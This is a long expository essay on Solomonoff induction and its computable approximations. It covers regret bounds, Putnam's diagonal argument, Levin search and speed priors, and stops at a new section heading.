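# Computable approximations to Solomonoff induction, and neural networks as approximators

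## What Solomonoff induction is and what it guarantees

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting the next symbols in a sequence. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the sequence and gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then drops the programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts from the rest according to their weights. Its appeal comes from a theorem that if some program generates the sequence, even one that uses random coin flips, the predictions converge on the best possible ones, and the length of that program limits the total error along the way. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but researchers use it as a standard for real predictors and have built restricted versions that can run. In recent years, they have also asked whether neural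 networks approximate it.

### Sequences, log loss and regret

A predictor sees bits one at a time and, before each bit, assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. Bits can encode any finite set of symbols, and Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, points out that time series and classification problems both fit this setting. The process that generates the bits is called the source, though some papers call it the "environment" or "task". It may be deterministic, like a program that prints the binary digits of π, or random, like a biased coin.

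The usual score for such a predictor is the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two, and 0.99 gives about 0.014. The loss is infinite if something happens that the predictor gave probability zero, so a sensible predictor rules nothing out without proof. The log loss is also a code length. An encoder and a decoder that share the predictor can store the sequence in a file whose length is within a couple of bits of the total log loss, which is why this literature treats prediction and compression as one problem.

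The total log loss on a sequence x is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole, because probabilities multiply over time and their logarithms add. On a random source such as a fair coin, even a perfect predictor's total loss grows without limit, since no predictor can average less than one bit per flip. The informative quantity is therefore the regret, which is a predictor's cumulative log loss minus that of the true source or of some named rival.

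### A mixture of three sources

A Bayesian mixture predicts a sequence from an unknown source by using a list of candidate sources. It gives each candidate a positive weight, with the weights summing to at most one, and assigns to any sequence the weighted sum of the candidates' probabilities. The probability that a given bit comes next is the mixture's probability for the sequence extended by that bit, divided by its probability for the sequence so far. The table shows an example with three candidates: a source that always prints 1, a source that prints four 1s and then 0s forever, and a fair coin. Each entry is a candidate's weight multiplied by the probability that the candidate gave to the data.

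| Source | Starting weight | After 1111 | After eight 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1/8 | 8/64 | 128/1024 |
| Four 1s, then 0s | 1/32 | 2/64 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/1024 |
| Total | 13/32 | 11/64 | 129/1024 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | 8.5/11 ≈ 0.77 | 128.5/129 ≈ 0.996 |

The coin starts with the largest weight but loses half of it at every step, because it gives each 1 a probability of only 1/2. The other two candidates both predicted all four 1s correctly, so the data does not distinguish between them, and "always 1" keeps the four-to-one lead it started with. The starting weights alone decide between explanations that fit equally well, so a preference for simplicity can enter through them.

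If the fifth bit is a 1, the second candidate is permanently ruled out. If it is a 0, the mixture's log loss on that bit is about 2.1 bits, because it had given a 0 a probability of 2.5/11. After that, it gives another 0 a probability of 0.9.

### Dominance and the regret bound

The mixture can never fall far behind any of its members, and the proof takes three lines. Write ξ for the mixture, μ for one of the sources in it and w for the weight of μ. For every sequence x:

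ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x)

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w)

regret of ξ against μ ≤ log₂(1/w)

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. The mixture therefore gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each member gives it, a property called dominance. The second line takes logarithms and the third rearranges. In the example, the regret against "always 1" can never exceed 3 bits. The actual limit is lower, about 1.70 bits, because the three starting weights add up to only 13/32 and "always 1" has 4/13 of that total. The regret is already 1.69 bits after eight 1s in a row, so an endless run of further 1s will add only about a hundredth of a bit in total.

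Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives the bound in this way and stresses that it holds on each individual sequence, without averaging, whether or not μ generated the data. One can therefore treat μ as a rival predictor instead of a hypothesis about how the data were generated. The bound then guarantees that the mixture predicts nearly as well as any rival in the pool.

A pool of three sources is too small. On the sequence 101010…, both deterministic candidates are ruled out by the second bit, and the mixture treats every later bit as a coin flip. Solomonoff instead included every source that a computer can simulate. This requires a weight for each of infinitely many sources, and he based the weights on the lengths of programs.

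### Programs, machines and Kolmogorov complexity

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other when its input begins with a description of that machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine, called the reference machine, output x. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line loop can print, with a thousand random digits, which a program has to contain more or less in full. The complexity K(μ) of a source μ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, so a fair coin has a very low complexity even though the sequences it produces have a very high one.

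The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then implies that the values 2^(−length) sum to at most one over all programs, so they can serve as weights.

Infinite sequences require a monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, and has a separate work tape on which it can move freely. It cannot change a bit that it has written, so more input can only lengthen the output. Whether a program's output starts with x is therefore well defined even if the program never halts.

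### The prior M

Solomonoff's prior gives a finite sequence x the value

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output on the reference machine starts with x. "Minimal" means that without its last bit the program would no longer get as far as the end of x. The condition stops the sum from counting the same program again with useless bits tacked on. There is an equivalent picture. Feed the reference machine an endless stream of fair coin flips as its program, and M(x) is the probability that what comes out starts with x, since any particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n). The prediction for a next bit of 1 is M(x1)/M(x), as with any mixture.

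M is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print x and then halt or run forever without printing more. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). A function that may lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show that M loses some probability at every x. If x has n bits, adding an instruction to stop after n bits to the front of any program that prints x gives a slightly longer program that prints x and nothing more. The fraction of M(x) that is lost is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Rescaling the probabilities of the two continuations so that they sum to one fixes this, and the convergence results still hold.

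Nothing in the definition of M mentions random sources. It adds up deterministic programs. Yet it is a Bayesian mixture over sources of every kind, and Wood and colleagues give a short proof. Every program that produces output on the universal machine has two parts: a header, which names some machine T, and a remainder, which serves as the input to T. The length of the program is the sum of the two lengths, so its weight is the product of two weights. Group the programs by header and the sum becomes

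M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of the header of T) · P_T(x)

where the sum now runs over machines, and P_T(x) is the probability that T, fed with coin flips, produces output starting with x. The flips that the header does not use up become the randomness of the source. A fair coin, for instance, is the machine that copies its input to its output. The machines taken together yield every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, and these include every computable probability distribution. Earlier work had established that M and such mixtures agree up to a constant factor; Wood and colleagues proved that the two constructions define exactly the same class of priors. Nor do the coin flips have to be fair. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proved that input bits from any other computable source lead to the same class, as long as that source gives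 no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

Dominance now follows directly. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states it as M(x) ≥ 2^(−length of the header of T) · P_T(x), while Hutter replaces the header length with K(μ), the length of the shortest description of the source μ. The regret of M against any computable source or predictor is thus at most about K bits. If a source has a 1,000-bit description, M's total log loss is at most about 1,000 bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the source from the start, however long the sequence is.

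### The bound on total error

Solomonoff used dominance to bound the error in M's predictions. Let μ be any computable source, and let the error at each step be the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to a symbol, summed over both symbols. The expected total error over all time is at most K(μ) ln 2, which is about 693 when K(μ) = 1,000. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) quote the theorem in this form in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Hutter and *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* count the error on only one symbol, and their limit is half as large. Some versions also add a constant that depends on the reference machine.

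The proof averages the regret bound over the sequences that μ generates. In natural-logarithm units, the average regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is at most K(μ) ln 2. The divergence is a sum of one term for each time step, and each term is at least as large as the squared differences at that step.

Because the total over infinitely many steps is finite, the differences tend to zero with probability one. A step at which M is wrong by 0.1 on each symbol adds 0.02 to the total, so with K = 1,000 the expected number of steps at least this bad is below 35,000. When the true probability is tiny, a small difference can still be a large relative error. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* therefore includes a separate theorem that the probability M gives to the symbols that come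 next, divided by the probability μ gives them, tends to one.

For deterministic sources, the guarantee can be stated more crudely as a count of errors. Grau-Moya and colleagues imagine a program of N bits that generates an endless stream, such as a simulation of a fluid, and observe that Solomonoff induction will make fewer than N errors on it and then predict perfectly. If we always predict the bit to which M assigns the higher probability, we make an error only when M gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2. Each error therefore adds at least one bit to the log loss, which totals at most about N bits.

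### When the errors come, and which ones never stop

The theorem bounds M's total error but gives no time after which M predicts perfectly. Rathmanner and Hutter note that bounds on the total "say nothing about the nth prediction". Consider a source that prints 1 for the first 10^100 steps and 0 from then on. Its program is hardly longer than the one for "always 1", since 10^100 can be written briefly, yet M is bound to mispredict the switch. Even after a long run of successes, an observer cannot tell whether M has made all its errors, because that would require knowing K(μ), and the source μ is unknown.

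After n ones in a row, M assigns a switch to 0 a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability is negligible after both 982,093 and 1,000,000 ones, but it is a little higher after 1,000,000 because a million is easier to describe, so a source that switches there has a shorter program.

Past data can tighten the guarantee. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the expected error still to come after n symbols is at most (K(μ | data so far) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ | data so far) is the length of the shortest description of the source given the data. In their example, a source repeats one picture whose complexity is about a million bits. The bound is of the order of a million at first, but tiny after one copy of the picture, because a very short program can repeat what came before. If the future is unlike the past, the old data shorten the description very little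 and the bound stays high.

Randomness in the source also limits how well M can predict. M's probabilities converge to those of the source, so on a fair coin they soon settle near 1/2, and M's guesses remain wrong half the time no matter how long the sequence. Its loss is one bit per flip, with almost no regret.

### The reference machine and short data

All these quantities depend on which universal machine serves as the reference, but the invariance theorem bounds the difference. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K measured on U exceeds K measured on V by at most c for every object. This is because a c-bit interpreter makes U behave like V, so adding it to the front of the shortest V-program for an object gives a program that produces the same object on U. Since c does not depend on the object, it becomes negligible per symbol as the data grow. The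 corresponding priors differ by a factor of at most 2^c in either direction.

For short data, the constant can be too large for the theorem to usefully limit how much the two machines disagree, as when the interpreter takes 1,000 bits and the sequence has only 100. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of one bit, and that for any short sequence and any continuation, one can pick a machine whose prior predicts that continuation.

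In the three-source mixture, a different reference machine might swap the weights of "always 1" and "four 1s, then 0s". The probability of another 1 after 1111 would then fall from 0.77 to 0.23, so the two versions of the mixture would favour different next bits given the same data. After eight 1s, the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.996 and 0.985. But Sterkenburg warns that two such priors need not converge on each other's predictions on every sequence. Researchers still dispute whether any machine is the natural choice.

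### History

Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered several models of prediction, including a mixture over all computable sources, which he noted could not be computed. The paper also contained an early form of Kolmogorov complexity and a hint of the invariance theorem. Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969 arrived at the complexity measure independently, so all three are founders of algorithmic information theory, the field that grew out of it. Solomonoff's definition of the prior was not fully rigorous, and *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* describes a flaw that Leonid Levin fixed. Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous in 1970 and 1971 using monotone machines and semimeasures, and proved that the prior dominates every semimeasure in its class. Solomonoff published the convergence theorem in 1978.

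## Why no computable predictor can match it

When people call Solomonoff induction uncomputable, they may mean that no program computes the Kolmogorov complexity K, that no program computes the prior M, or that no computable predictor has M's guarantee. The last claim matters most, because it rules out every computable substitute for M as well as M itself.

K is uncomputable. If a program could compute it, we could add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a number far larger than the length of the whole program. The program would then be a description of that string shorter than the string's complexity, which is a contradiction because complexity is the length of the shortest description.

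Avoiding K doesn't make the predictor computable. The regret bound holds for any positive weights, so one could put all the computable sources in a list and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but no program can list all the computable sources and nothing else. An argument from 1963 shows that a computable method that doesn't use a list would fail too.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in a paper later reprinted as *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979). He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam required that such a formula eventually detect any computable pattern, as he thought human methods would, and that a computer be able to evaluate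 it. He then proved that no formula meets both conditions.

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which its log loss is at least one bit at every step. The sequence is built one bit at a time, by computing the predictor's forecast from the bits so far and then outputting a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's total loss is therefore at least n bits after n steps. The sequence is computable because a program for it needs only the predictor and a few extra lines. A second predictor that runs this program predicts every bit with certainty and has no loss, so the first predictor's regret grows without limit. M's total loss on the same sequence never exceeds about the length of that program.

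Laplace's rule of succession is a simple predictor to try this on. After n bits, of which k were 1s, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. The table shows the first six steps, with ties going to 0.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit output | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
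| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The output begins 010101 and alternates forever. Laplace's rule counts the 1s and ignores their order, so it loses about 7.1 bits on the first six symbols, while treating each one as a coin flip would lose only six. A programmer could repair the rule by mixing it with a source that alternates, but after any number of such repairs the result is still a computable predictor, and there is still a sequence it predicts badly.

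Carnap responded that he wanted to cover only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of a symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. He said no physicist would seriously consider Putnam's example, a law that picks out the prime-numbered positions in a sequence. Putnam insisted that existing scientific methods could establish that law, and that an adequate formula therefore had to be able to as well.

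Putnam believed that his argument did not apply to another method, in which scientists propose hypotheses over time and we predict with the earliest one that still fits the data. Sterkenburg, drawing on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that if a program generates the proposals, they will miss some computable pattern. If no program could generate them, the method as a whole is uncomputable, and a Bayesian mixture could use the same proposals. Putnam's argument therefore applies to every method of prediction, Bayesian or not.

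### The worst text for a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If its weights are fixed and its arithmetic is deterministic, it is a computable predictor. Putnam's procedure then builds a sequence that the model predicts badly by always choosing the token with the lowest predicted probability as the next one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that probability is at most 1/100,000, so the model's log loss is at least 16.6 bits per token.

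Suppose the model has a billion weights of 16 bits each. The weights and the loop around them make a program of about 16 billion bits, so M's total loss on the text is at most about 16 billion bits. The language model's loss passes that limit after slightly less than a billion tokens and keeps growing. If the model reads only a fixed number of past tokens, it has finitely many possible inputs, so the text eventually settles into a repeating cycle. The model mispredicts every token in every repetition. Training the model further on the text as it arrives does not help, because the training procedure is computable and the loop can include it.

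Such text need not arise in practice. To produce it, a source has to run the model, or something equivalent, at every step, which weather systems and human authors do not do. Someone with a copy of the weights could do it easily, with one run of the model per token. Putnam's argument therefore matters if an adversary chooses the data, but it does not show how well the model will predict data that nobody designed against it.

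### How M escapes the argument

Putnam's procedure, applied to M itself, defines a sequence that M mispredicts forever. M's guarantee still holds, because it covers only computable sequences. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use this sequence to prove that M is uncomputable. If M were computable, the sequence would be too, and dominance would keep the probability M assigns to the sequence's first n bits above some fixed positive number for every n. But that probability is at most 2^(−n) by construction, so it eventually falls below any such number.

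Levin found a class of priors that, unlike the class of computable probability distributions, contains its own universal mixture. Sterkenburg compares his step to a standard one in the theory of computation. Suppose we could list all the programs that take a number and always return a number. We could then write a program that, given i, runs the i-th program on i and adds one to the result. It always returns a number but differs from every program on the list, so no such list can be complete. If we also admit programs that may run forever, a complete list exists. The program that adds one is on it, say at position j, and it never finishes when given j. Ord and Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that, in general, a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function.

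Levin's class consists of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, which are the counterpart of programs that may never finish. To approximate M(x), we run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever a program of that length has printed x. The total never falls, and it converges on M(x). A function that can be approximated this way is called lower semicomputable. K(x) is instead approximated from above, because each program found that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), and the lowest bound never rises as the search continues.

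M escapes Putnam's argument only because it loses probability. If a prior lost none, its values for the sixteen four-bit strings would sum to exactly one, and subtracting lower bounds on fifteen of them from one would give an upper bound on the sixteenth. As the lower bounds improved, the upper and lower bounds on each value would converge, so the prior would be computable and Putnam's argument would apply. M loses an unknown amount of probability, so subtraction does not give an upper bound that converges to the true value.

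### Forecasts without an error bar

Prediction uses the ratio M(x1)/M(x) rather than M(x) alone. As the approximation runs, the numerator and denominator both rise, so the ratio can move either way. Leike and Hutter proved that the predictions are not lower semicomputable, meaning that no procedure can produce estimates that only rise and converge to them. Their proof relies on an earlier result that there are uncomputable sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it, yet M's probability for the copied bit does not converge to one.

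Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If a program could approximate M's predictions from below, a second program could use it to compute rising lower bounds on the probability of another 1 after one 1, after two, after three and so on, until one of these bounds exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and M learns it. The second program then prints that many 1s and a 0. It repeats the search for further 1s after this 0, prints the 1s it finds and another 0, and continues in this way forever. The search always succeeds, since any finite beginning followed by endless 1s is also computable. The resulting sequence is computable, but M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts M's guarantee. The proof needs lower bounds because a lower bound above 1/2 shows that the probability itself is above 1/2, whereas an estimate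 above 1/2 might later fall.

M's predictions are still limit-computable, which means that some program produces a series of estimates that converges on the right value. Leike and Hutter call such a program an "anytime algorithm" because the user can stop it at any time and take the current answer. That answer is close to the correct one if the program has run long enough, but the user cannot tell whether it has.

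For example, suppose that after an hour, the programs that print x and then 1 have a total weight of 9/1024, and those that print x and then 0 have a total weight of 1/1024. After rescaling, the estimate for a 1 is 0.9. Then a six-bit program that had printed nothing prints x followed by 0. This adds 16/1024 to the weight for 0, and the estimate for a 1 drops to about 0.35. No general method could have predicted this drop, because predicting what an unfinished program will do requires solving the halting problem, which no program can do. It is also impossible to compute error bars that always contain M's forecast and shrink to zero width, because their lower ends would be the rising lower bounds that Sterkenburg's proof rules out.

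Leike and Hutter also consider a version of M that excludes every program whose output eventually stops. This removes the lost probability, apart from a constant factor, but makes the prior harder to approximate. A program that has printed nothing for a long time may still print another bit, so the approximation may have to exclude and readmit the same program repeatedly.

| Quantity | What a program can produce |
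|---|---|
| K(x) | Upper bounds that fall to the true value |
| M(x) | Lower bounds that rise to the true value |
| M's forecast of the next bit | Estimates that converge but can move either way |
| The version of M without programs that stop printing | For some reference machines, not even estimates that converge |

Carnap and Putnam had a larger goal than predicting bits. They wanted probabilities for statements in a language rich enough for science, and these can be much further from being computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a 1982 framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir that gives every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of one. Defining these probabilities in the language of arithmetic would also define arithmetical truth in it, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible, so no program can approximate them even in the limit.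 When Mercier and colleagues base the framework on provability instead of truth, arithmetic can define the probabilities, but they remain uncomputable.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

Every computable predictor fails on some sequence. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short program can succeed on all the reasonably simple sequences either. He considers predictors that have unlimited time, memory and data and that name a single next bit. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many errors on it.

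Some very complex sequences are easy to learn in this sense. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however complicated the beginning. But suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n. Putnam's procedure gives a sequence that p gets wrong at every step, and whose complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant. Since p does not learn this sequence, its complexity must be greater than n, so K(p) is at least n minus a constant. Randomised predictors do no better, because a program can simulate one many times to estimate which bit it is less likely to guess.

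Legg also shows that a predictor of about n bits can learn all sequences of complexity up to n. His predictor stores the number h of programs of up to n bits that print forever. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit of one that agrees with the data. Without h, it could not tell when to stop waiting for slow programs. The predictor can be used if h is given, but no general procedure computes h. Legg also proves that, for any consistent formal system that can express these claims, there is a value of n beyond which no predictor can be proved in the system to learn all sequences of complexity up to n. He puts this value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and reference machine.

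The theorem matters less in practice than it first appears to, because the difficult sequences are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. It runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next bit using the first that fits the data. Any sequence that requires a complex predictor must therefore exceed this time limit for infinitely many n, and Legg considers such sequences "practically impossible to compute". His short predictor is also impractical, since it needs about 10^61 steps to predict one bit after seeing 100. Legg notes that the lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, so this predictor avoids being long only by being slow.

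### Whether approximation in the limit is enough

Leike and Hutter argue that a theoretical ideal is useless if nobody can approximate it, so they require any ideal to be at least limit-computable. M's predictions meet this standard. A defender of Solomonoff induction could say that this is enough, because with enough computing time we can get as close to M's forecast as we like.

M's guarantee covers an endless series of forecasts, and the user has to decide when to stop computing each one. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can make this decision, the approximation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's procedure produces a computable sequence on which that predictor fails. If no program can make the decision, the user has no method to follow. Spending more time in later rounds does not help, because a schedule such as doubling the time every round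 is still computable and can be used to build a sequence on which the predictor fails.

Relaxing the definition of a prediction method to include everything limit-computable doesn't remove the problem. Putnam's argument, now using an imaginary device that answers every question about whether a program halts, shows that no limit-computable predictor does nearly as well as every other. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem recurs at every higher level of uncomputability.

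I think the defence succeeds only in part. Limit-computability gives programs a well-defined value to approximate for each forecast, but no program that does so has M's guarantee. Two such programs may disagree forever on data from a computable source. Sterkenburg also argues that, with a suitable reference machine, any computable predictor counts as an approximation. A computable mixture can still have low regret against every member of a smaller pool of predictors, and time-bounded variants of M get such a guarantee by restricting or penalising slow programs.

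## Charging programs for their running time

One way to get a computable version of M is to cut off its sum at fixed limits. Another is to keep every program but give slower ones less weight, so that the programs there hasn't been time to run can change the forecast only slightly.

### Cutting off the sum

Grau-Moya and colleagues, who use samples from it to train neural networks, define a computable version of M with three limits. A program may have at most L bits, the reference machine stops it after s steps, and the output may have at most n symbols. For a sequence x within the last limit,

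M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs of at most L bits whose output after s steps starts with x. If x has more than n symbols, the value is zero. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs to run, each for at most s steps, so the computation always ends. As all three limits go to infinity, the value rises to M(x).

The truncated prior keeps M's guarantee for programs within the limits. If one of them prints the data, the total log loss is at most that program's length. But a program that exceeds either limit, even by one bit or one step, gets no weight, and if the data come from such a program, the log loss may be infinite.

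Truncation does the most harm when the source is random. The programs that let M handle coin flips contain the flips, so they grow by one bit per flip. With L = 1,000, fewer than 2^1001 programs remain, and each can print only one sequence of 1,010 bits. There are 2^1010 such sequences, so more than 99.8% of them have probability zero. After about a thousand flips of a fair coin, usually no remaining program matches the data, and the truncated prior cannot make a forecast. Raising L as the data arrive avoids this, but Putnam's procedure still defeats the predictor if a program sets the schedule for raising L.

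### Levin search

In the early 1970s, Levin found a way to run every program without fixing limits in advance. His method solves search problems, in which we know x and want some y such that g(y) = x, for a function g that a computer can evaluate quickly. In factoring, for instance, x is the number to be factored, y is a pair of smaller numbers, and g multiplies them. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, and checks whether anything they print is a solution. Kraft's inequality ensures that the fractions sum to at most one.

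An ordinary computer can divide its time among programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length l ≤ i bits for 2^(i−l) steps. If no answer passes the check, it starts again with the next phase. The table gives the number of steps for each program.

| Phase | 1-bit program | 2-bit program | 3-bit program | 4-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
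| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A program of l bits that needs t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least l + log₂ t. Levin's complexity Kt is the lowest such cost among all the programs that print x:

Kt(x) = min (length of p + log₂ of the number of steps p takes to print x)

One extra bit of program length counts as much as doubling the running time. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because the search finds a program for x after finitely many phases, and any program that would give x a lower value would have finished by then.

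Suppose two programs print the same solution. One is 20 bits long and takes 2^40 steps, and the other is 50 bits long and takes 2^6. Length plus the base-2 logarithm of running time is 60 for the first and 56 for the second, so the search gets the solution from the longer program, in phase 56. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so the whole search takes up to 2^57 steps, or about four and a half years at a billion steps a second, while the 50-bit program alone would take 64 billionths of a second.

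*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the general bound. If a program of l bits solves the problem, Levin search takes at most 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its answer. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes this as only a constant factor, since it does not depend on the instance x. For the 50-bit program, the constant is about 10^15. Hutter's own algorithm reduces the factor to five when a formal proof can establish that a program is correct and how long it takes. The algorithm also has to search through proofs, which adds an amount of time that is the same for every x but grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

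In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem*, an article based on a 2021 talk, Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. Each unnecessary bit in the reference machine's description of a program doubles the search time, so the size of the constant depends heavily on how concisely the machine can express useful programs. He takes the success of mathematicians as a hint that human brains have an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing, though he admits this is "just a feeling".

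### Two speed priors

Levin search can stop at the first answer that passes the check. A predictor has no such check, because many programs fit the data so far and disagree about the next bit, so it has to weigh them against each other. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned the phases of the search into weights. He objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His prior is

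S(x) = Σ_i 2^(−i) Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i. To sample from it, we can choose phase i with probability 2^(−i), feed the machine coin flips as its program, and stop the program when it has used up its time for that phase.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant that divides each program's weight in M by its running time:

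S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Each program's weight in this "Kt prior" is 2^(−(length + log₂ t(p, x))), where length + log₂ t(p, x) is the quantity Levin search minimizes. They also show that Schmidhuber's prior is, within a factor of two, the same sum with 2^(−2 × length) in place of 2^(−length). Length counts twice because a longer program starts with less weight and also gets a smaller share of the time in each phase.

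The difference matters for the two programs in the example.

| Prior | 20 bits, 2^40 steps | 50 bits, 2^6 steps | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | 2^(−20) | 2^(−50) | Short program, by 2^30 |
| Kt prior | 2^(−60) | 2^(−56) | Fast program, by 2^4 |
| Schmidhuber's prior | 2^(−80) | 2^(−106) | Short program, by about 2^26 |

The original speed prior thus prefers the slow program almost as strongly as M does.

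The ratio between two programs' weights stays fixed in M until the data contradict one of them, but in the speed priors it also changes as the programs run. Suppose the 20-bit program spends its 2^40 steps on preparation and then prints one bit per step, while the 50-bit program prints at the same rate after its first 64 steps. Once each has printed 960 bits, their running times are about 2^40 and 2^10, and the Kt prior gives them equal weight. From then on it gives the 20-bit program more weight, and the ratio approaches 2^30, the same as in M.

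The penalty for a one-off delay therefore fades, but the penalty for needing ever more time per bit does not. Filan and colleagues prove that if some program prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, then programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) contribute a vanishing share of the Kt prior. They also prove that the sequences no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Schmidhuber had proved similar properties for his own prior.

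### Which sources they learn

Each prior gives a deterministic sequence at least as much weight as any one program that prints it contributes. The total log loss is therefore at most log₂ of the program's running time plus its length for the Kt prior, or plus twice its length for Schmidhuber's. If a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits, log₂ of its running time is about 40 after a million bits. The bound is then about 1,040 bits for the Kt prior and 2,040 for Schmidhuber's, compared with about 1,000 for M. These bounds also limit the number of errors, as M's does.

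These bounds grow slowly with the data, whereas M's is constant. Filan and colleagues conclude that both priors make at most on the order of log n errors in n steps on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, meaning that it prints n bits in at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps.

For random sources, they prove a bound only for the Kt prior. It covers every source for which a polynomial-time program can estimate the probability of any finite sequence to within a constant factor. Let each prediction incur a loss between 0 and 1, and let L be the expected total loss over n steps of a forecaster who knows the source. The expected total loss of a forecaster who uses the Kt prior exceeds L by at most

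2D + 2√(L · D)

where D is the expected regret in natural-logarithm units and grows no faster than a constant times log n. The constant depends on the source. Since L is at most n, the excess is at most of order √(n log n), and the average excess per step goes to zero. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and D has reached 50 after a million flips. A forecaster who knows the bias always guesses heads and makes about 300,000 errors. The Kt prior adds at most about 7,850.

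The proof constructs a decoder, a program that turns fair coin flips into output with the source's probabilities. If the source μ gives a sequence x of length n probability μ(x), the decoder prints x in polynomial time using about −log₂ μ(x) flips. It therefore contributes about μ(x) divided by a power of n to the Kt prior, and taking the logarithm gives a regret of order log n. Schmidhuber's prior counts the flips twice, so the same decoder contributes only about μ(x)² divided by a power of n. When the source is a fair coin, the resulting bound allows an extra bit of loss on every flip, so it gives no useful guarantee.

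A weak bound does not show that the predictions are bad, and Filan and colleagues leave open whether Schmidhuber's prior can learn random sources. They suspect that the bound they proved for the Kt prior does not hold for Schmidhuber's. A rough calculation supports their suspicion. If decoders for the 70% coin were the only programs that mattered, Schmidhuber's prior would weight heads and tails in the ratio 0.7² to 0.3², giving heads a probability of about 0.84. Heads would be the right guess on every flip, but its probability would be too high. Other programs in the sum might correct this, so the calculation is not a proof. It is unclear whether anyone has settled the question since 2016.

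### Whether slow explanations are less likely

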